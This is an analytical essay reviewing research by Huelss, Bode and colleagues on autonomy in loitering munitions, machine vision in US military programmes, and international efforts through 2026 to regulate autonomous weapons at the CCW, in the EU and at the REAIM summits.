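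*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes separately how each weapon flies, how it finds and attacks targets, and what its operator is supposed to do. It does not give the weapons an autonomy score.

All 24 systems appeared to have some automated or autonomous navigation. Advertisements and other public descriptions suggest that at least eight had software for recognising targets or objects. Bode and Watts found references to AI in only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Manufacturers advertised most of the weapons as keeping a human in the loop, and a majority reportedly let the operator call off an attack. By contrast, many writers classify the Israeli Harpy, an older weapon that targets radars, as autonomous.

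The targets have changed as well. Early loitering munitions were large and targeted radars, while many newer ones are small enough for infantry to carry. Fourteen of the 24 could carry fragmentation warheads meant to attack people, and companies promoted several for use in cities. Some can also be launched from aircraft, which widens the area they might strike. An operator who launches such a weapon may know less about where, when and against whom it will use force.

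These findings rest on weak data. Much of the information comes from manufacturers trying to sell their weapons, as Bode and Watts warned in a 2023 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross. They quote the head of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". Companies may boast about autonomy to customers and play it down before the UN. The rules under which soldiers operate the weapons are also usually secret, so Bode and Watts describe "latent" capabilities without claiming that armies use them.

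In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli, Libya, had attacked retreating fighters in 2020 with drones or with "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". Newspapers presented this as the first autonomous attack on people. The claim takes up one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages, and the word "or" leaves it unclear which weapon hit whom. The manufacturer's chief executive replied that the company's autonomous technology was mostly for navigation.

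Bode and Watts recommend a binding treaty under which a person would assess each target directly and in real time. They want limits on how long these weapons may search and how large an area they may cover, and a ban on machine learning in their targeting functions. They would prohibit autonomous attacks on people and keep loitering munitions that function as autonomous weapons out of populated areas. They also want governments to publish more about how operators are trained and how they control the weapons.

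The first recommendation is that states "affirm, retain, and strengthen the current standard" of human assessment. Bode and Watts found that this standard was widely accepted, at least in how manufacturers present their products. So practice seems to have produced a norm that protects human control, alongside the trend towards weakening it. Huelss's theory allows for this, but most of the examples in the joint work with Bode are of practices that weaken human control.

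By 2026 cheap drones had also changed the work of air defence crews. Iran answered American and Israeli strikes with daily missile and drone attacks on Israel and Gulf states, according to The Conway Daily Sun. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* reported that stocks of Patriot interceptors were shrinking fast and that the Army needed cheaper ways to stop drones. Large attacks leave less time for each decision, which probably strengthens the case for automating air defence. They provide less evidence about autonomy in the attacking weapons. Bode and Watts had excluded Iran's Shahed-136, partly because it flies to stored coordinates and may not count as a loitering munition. Americans for Responsible Innovation nevertheless list Harpy-class weapons, along with Patriot and Aegis, among those that can select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions.

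### Machine vision and the fog of war

Huelss's article on vision and "AI" in the US military turns from firing weapons to an earlier step, how armed forces know what is in front of them. It borrows the term "scopic regime" from research on drones, meaning an established way of seeing and the claims to truth that people base on it. In drone warfare, the view from above has such authority that supporters compare it to the eye of God. In a "post-scopic" regime, human sight would no longer be the main basis for knowing and acting. People would still look at screens, but software would already have selected what they see. Huelss calls this process "de-visualisation".

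The main example is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a Pentagon plan to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces and use AI to process the data. Huelss compares its 2022 strategy summary with Air Force colonel John Boyd's older "OODA loop", in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts. JADC2 reduces the steps to "sense", "make sense" and "act", and assigns much of the first two to machines.

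Huelss finds the same ambition in Project Maven, which began in 2017 and uses software to pick out objects in drone footage so that analysts don't have to watch video for eleven hours. He also examines SKYNET's maps of phone data and a 2023 demonstration by the company Palantir, in which an operator types questions to a chatbot, which suggests military actions. Another company, Anduril, advertises that its Lattice software presents "decision points – not noise".

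These programmes are meant to lift the "fog of war", the uncertainty in battle that the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz described. Huelss doubts that they will, for two reasons. A tidy display leaves out details that might make an operator hesitate, such as signs that a person is a civilian. Machine vision can also fail in ways that people would not expect. In one experiment, researchers altered pictures of dogs with digital noise too faint for people to notice, and a neural network classified them all as ostriches. In another, a printed patch beside a banana made the software classify the image as a toaster. Unlike ordinary camouflage, which hides an object, this kind of attack can make a machine report something that isn't there. Huelss expects an "algorithmic fog of war", in which operators act on high-confidence labels that they cannot check.

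The experiments show that machine vision is not all-knowing, but not that it is worse than human vision, because Huelss gives no error rates for either in combat. The attacks worked on particular image classifiers, and Huelss notes that physical conditions limit such attacks outside the laboratory. Much of the other evidence consists of strategy papers and advertising, which describe what officials and companies hope for. Huelss acknowledges that little information about JADC2 is public.

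Huelss also writes that warnings about these attacks are almost absent from official military discussion, but then describes a Pentagon programme, announced in 2019, to protect AI against deception. As with the Patriot, people inside the military had recognised the weakness.

Air defence crews had stopped relying on direct sight of their targets long before JADC2. The Patriot's computers display their results as icons on a screen, according to an MIT Technology Review article on the 2003 accidents. The crew that fired on the Tornado was judging one of these icons. JADC2 and Maven would extend this practice to people and vehicles on the ground, where observers have more often been able to correct the machine by looking for themselves.

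## What the argument means for treaties, the EU and international summits

If armed forces set standards by using weapons, diplomats who want to limit autonomous weapons start at a disadvantage. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 and still have no binding rule on them. In their 2022 book, Bode and Huelss partly blame the CCW's consensus rule, which allows any state to block a decision. They also criticise many states for framing the debate in a way that leaves out the weapons diplomats could learn most from.

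### The limits of arms control

States have never agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. The definition is a political choice because it determines which of a state's own weapons a treaty would restrict. Some delegations discuss mines, torpedoes, sentry guns and air defence systems because these show how the human role in using force has already changed. Others want to discuss only "fully autonomous" weapons and treat weapons already in service as acceptable. Diplomats can also narrow the debate through the pictures they show. In August 2018, the Swedish delegation showed a picture of an anti-tank warhead with an autonomous trigger in an empty desert, where nobody would have to tell a civilian from a soldier.

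If Bode and Huelss are right about air defence, crews already work to a low standard of human control. A treaty that covered only future weapons would leave this standard in place, and governments could later cite the standard as a model of adequate control.

The talks are also slow. The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons met six times between November 2017 and September 2020, usually for five days, or about 30 days in total. In 2018 and 2019 delegates argued into the early hours over the wording of a final report that had no legal force. Opponents of regulation warned that rules might stifle civilian technology, because much of the software also has peaceful uses. Bode and Huelss reply that chemicals and lasers have peaceful uses too, yet states found ways to ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers.

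### Weapons regulated before and after use

The book compares four twentieth-century weapons. States regulated submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons only after using them in war. They banned blinding lasers before the weapons were fully operational, through a CCW protocol adopted in 1995 that took effect in 1998. Bode and Huelss use the comparison to criticise research that begins with the public debate after a weapon's first use. By then, they argue, armed forces may already have set their own standards.

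The history of submarine warfare supports this pessimism. In 1936 states agreed that a submarine must bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, and both sides broke the rule in the Second World War. Chemical weapons are a better precedent for regulation, because states came to stigmatise them after armies had used them on a huge scale.

The laser ban is the best counterargument to Bode and Huelss. States negotiated it within the CCW, under the same consensus rule that now delays the talks on autonomous weapons. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer considers international rules on autonomy difficult but feasible, and proposes basing them on a duty to keep weapons under human control. Such a duty would partly avoid the dispute over definitions, because it concerns what people do with a weapon.

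But blinding lasers were an easier case because they were one kind of device with one forbidden effect, and no army yet depended on them. Autonomous targeting is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, and some armies have relied on it for decades. The laser ban is therefore a more useful precedent for weapons that few states have fielded, such as those that select people as targets, than for air defence.

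In the book, Bode and Huelss see "important normative benefits" in a treaty that expresses a moral wish to ban autonomous weapons, even if the leading military powers do not join. They do object to studying these weapons only through law, because that can miss what armed forces have come to consider acceptable. By 2023 they were arguing openly that new legal rules were necessary.

### China, Russia and the United States

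Bode and Huelss made this case with Anna Nadibaidze, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Tom Watts in *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons* (2023), which compared three of the largest developers of the technology. They used statements and working papers from the CCW talks, national strategies, reports about weapons programmes, and their own observations of the meetings.

China looks like the most willing of the three. It supports a treaty against fully autonomous weapons and has cited the laser protocol as a model. But its 2018 position paper listed five essential features of such a weapon. It must be lethal, operate without human control during the entire task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of the circumstances, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would therefore not cover a weapon that its operators could switch off. Chinese companies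 already make loitering munitions that can reportedly fly on their own and identify targets. The authors think China's main worry is that a more advanced rival, especially the United States, could use autonomous weapons to dominate others. They saw no great urgency from the Chinese delegation at the meetings.

Russia opposes any new binding rule. Its diplomats call the discussion "premature" because, they say, autonomous weapons are a future technology, and they want to exclude existing systems from it. Yet they cite experience with existing systems when they praise the precision of autonomy. Russia also says that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Bode and colleagues contrast its assurances about humanitarian law with its conduct in Ukraine. In July 2022, for instance, Russian officials said that "high-precision" missiles had hit a meeting of Ukrainian officers in Vinnytsia.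 The missiles had struck a residential area and killed more than 20 civilians.

The United States has a national policy on autonomous weapons but opposes a ban. The Pentagon's 2012 directive requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that American diplomats describe as flexible. At first, the diplomats were fairly open to discussing the weapons' dangers, but as competition with China and Russia grew, they emphasized the benefits more, arguing that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians and that states should encourage such innovation.

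In papers from 2018 and 2019, the United States also presented two air defence systems, Phalanx and Aegis, as models of appropriate interaction between people and machines. This is some of the best evidence in the article for the theory Huelss and Bode share, because a government is offering an existing military routine as a standard for others. The rest of the comparison supports the theory less directly. According to its subtitle, the article compares "practices", but much of its evidence is what delegations said in Geneva and what governments planned to buy. It contains little about how Chinese, Russian or American soldiers operate their weapons.

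### A treaty without the great powers

The authors conclude that the CCW is unlikely to produce binding rules, but that states have other routes. They could negotiate in the UN General Assembly, which can decide by a two-thirds majority, as they did for the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. They could also set up a separate process, as Canada and others did for landmines, and Norway, Ireland and others did for cluster munitions. The authors expect that states from the Global South could take the lead.

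China, Russia and the United States would probably not join a treaty on autonomous weapons at first. The authors argue that a treaty would still help to make these weapons illegitimate and owning them more politically damaging. Critics of the nuclear ban treaty doubt that a treaty puts any pressure on states convinced they need the weapon, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. However, many more countries could acquire autonomous weapons than nuclear weapons. In their book, Bode and Huelss cite a count of at least 102 countries with military drone programmes, many of them with modest armed forces. A treaty that bound only such countries could still slow the spread of autonomous weapons.

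Bode and colleagues point to a proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to attack people. It would also limit what the rest can target, and where and for how long they can be used. Bode and colleagues add that any new principles will be ambiguous, which leaves states discretion in applying them, and that the principles' success depends on how far they address norms already established in practice.

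This condition follows from Huelss's earlier work on what administrations do to a norm after politicians have agreed on it. A treaty might require "meaningful human control" but leave each army to decide what that means for its crews. An army could then declare that its present routine complies. To prevent this, negotiators would have to specify details such as how much time an operator must have and what information the operator must see. Armed forces tend to keep these details secret, so such a treaty would be unusually hard to negotiate and verify.

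### The EU's front door and back door

Officials who want to write such detailed rules need technical knowledge, and companies hold much of it. In *Constructing Expertise*, Bode and Huelss (2023) examine how this dependence affects the European Union. They describe the EU as both a "rule-maker" and a "rule-taker" on military AI, and they find that it treats companies as experts in both roles.

The EU openly involves companies in its rule-making. It has set up expert panels to inform its initiatives, including the Global Tech Panel, which brought technology executives into contact with EU foreign policy officials. In its articles about the panel, the EU's diplomatic service highlighted seven tweets by five members, including Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. This selection shows whom the EU presented as experts, but it is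 weaker evidence that their advice changed a policy.

Companies indirectly influence regulation when they design the technology. Suppose a firm builds a targeting program that shows an operator one recommendation and a button to approve it. The firm has decided much of what "human oversight" will mean for that operator, perhaps years before an official drafts a rule on it. Bode and Huelss argue that the EU's approach to regulation takes shape around such choices. They call the resulting authority "liquid" because it mixes the formal power of political institutions with the informal influence of people regarded as knowledgeable.

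The idea that private engineers shape norms through their design choices extends Huelss's older argument about officials and indicators to people with no public mandate. This influence is also harder to test than that of panels, which have members and minutes. To show that a design choice shaped an EU rule, a researcher has to trace it from the company to the text of the rule.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, excludes systems that serve purely military purposes, although the EU pays for developing military AI through the European Defence Fund. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* mentions the €18 million FaRADAI project, which involves several companies, and warns that technology developed under the exemption could later reach civilians without meeting the Act's standards. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has recommended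 that the EU harmonise its civilian and military rules. It also suggests that international talks on military AI adopt the Act's focus on specific risks.

Company influence may be only one reason for the EU's weak role. In *The European Union's missing voice*, Javadi, Onderco and Vanhoonacker study why member states have mostly tried to shape the rules on military AI in forums outside the EU. They doubt that the usual explanation, the EU's limited powers over defence, is enough, since the EU found ways to give Ukraine strong support after 2022. They describe the governments' behaviour as "forum shopping", in which a state takes an issue to the institution that suits it best. If they are right, the EU takes rules from others partly because its members prefer to make them elsewhere.

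### Decision-support systems and the REAIM summits

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. AutoNorms responded in 2025 with its *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*, which analyses decision-support systems. It lists Huelss as one of five team members, with Bode, Nadibaidze, Qiao-Franco and Qiaochu Zhang. The research it relies on is mostly by others. Its footnotes cite four works by various combinations of Bode, Nadibaidze and Zhang, none of which Huelss co-wrote.

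The team starts from "human agency", which it defines as the capacity to understand what a system does, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that keeps someone responsible. People and programs share this agency when they work together, and the program can increase or reduce the human share. Operators may trust a recommendation even when they know the system makes mistakes. Time pressure and programs that offer only a few options make this worse. In the worst case, the person approves the recommendation only as a formality, and the team argues that the program then plays a role comparable to an autonomous weapon's.

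Long talks about autonomous weapons can miss this problem because they concentrate on the end of the targeting process, when a weapon selects and attacks a target. AutoNorms recommends that the General Assembly's committee on disarmament focus on decision support. It also recommends that states map both good and harmful practices, from design to the review after use, and develop operational standards from the bottom up alongside formal rules. Nadibaidze (2025) mapped practices for the follow-up project, AutoPractices, and lists Huelss in the research team.

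The recommendations follow closely from the theory, since people who make norms without noticing would first have to become aware that they are doing so. They also carry a risk, which *Constructing Expertise* helps to identify, that standards from below will come largely from those who build and use the systems. The submission proposes that states work with academics, civil society and international organisations, but does not name companies as partners. Yet it is hard to see how anyone could write operational standards for commercial software without the firms that make it.

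The submission mentions the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) as one of the few places where participants discuss decision support. These meetings bring together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, and end in non-binding declarations. The first was in The Hague in 2023 and the second in Seoul in 2024. AutoNorms welcomes the discussion there but considers it too limited, particularly because UN bodies have hardly taken up the topic. Its submission cites a 2024 essay by Bode and Nadibaidze on human-machine interaction and the idea of "responsible AI".

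The summits avoid the CCW's consensus rule but have not won over the largest military powers. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, but the United States and China did not, Reuters reported.

### The negotiations in late 2026

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty, and the CCW's review conference in November was the obvious occasion. In October seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 30 days over two years and a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty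 talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

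Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was then weakened. The proposed "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the draft at about two in the morning on Saturday, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to Russian and American opposition.

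States have until 2028 to "elaborate" an accord by consensus, but they have not committed to making it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that others might view it less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", which is close to what Huelss and Bode have argued since 2018.

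The outcome matches the 2023 forecast that the CCW would not deliver binding rules. It is weaker evidence that weapons practices create norms, because power politics can also explain it. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argues that great powers resist regulation to protect their military advantage and status, and that the consensus rule lets each of them block a decision. On this account, Russia and the United States would have resisted a treaty even if air defence crews had never developed a norm of human control.

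The 163 votes in October exceed two thirds of the UN's 193 members, so there appear to be enough votes for the General Assembly route. But voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than a treaty would, and some of these states may refuse to negotiate without the main military powers. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules must now pursue them outside the CCW, as Bode, Huelss and their colleagues recommended in 2023.
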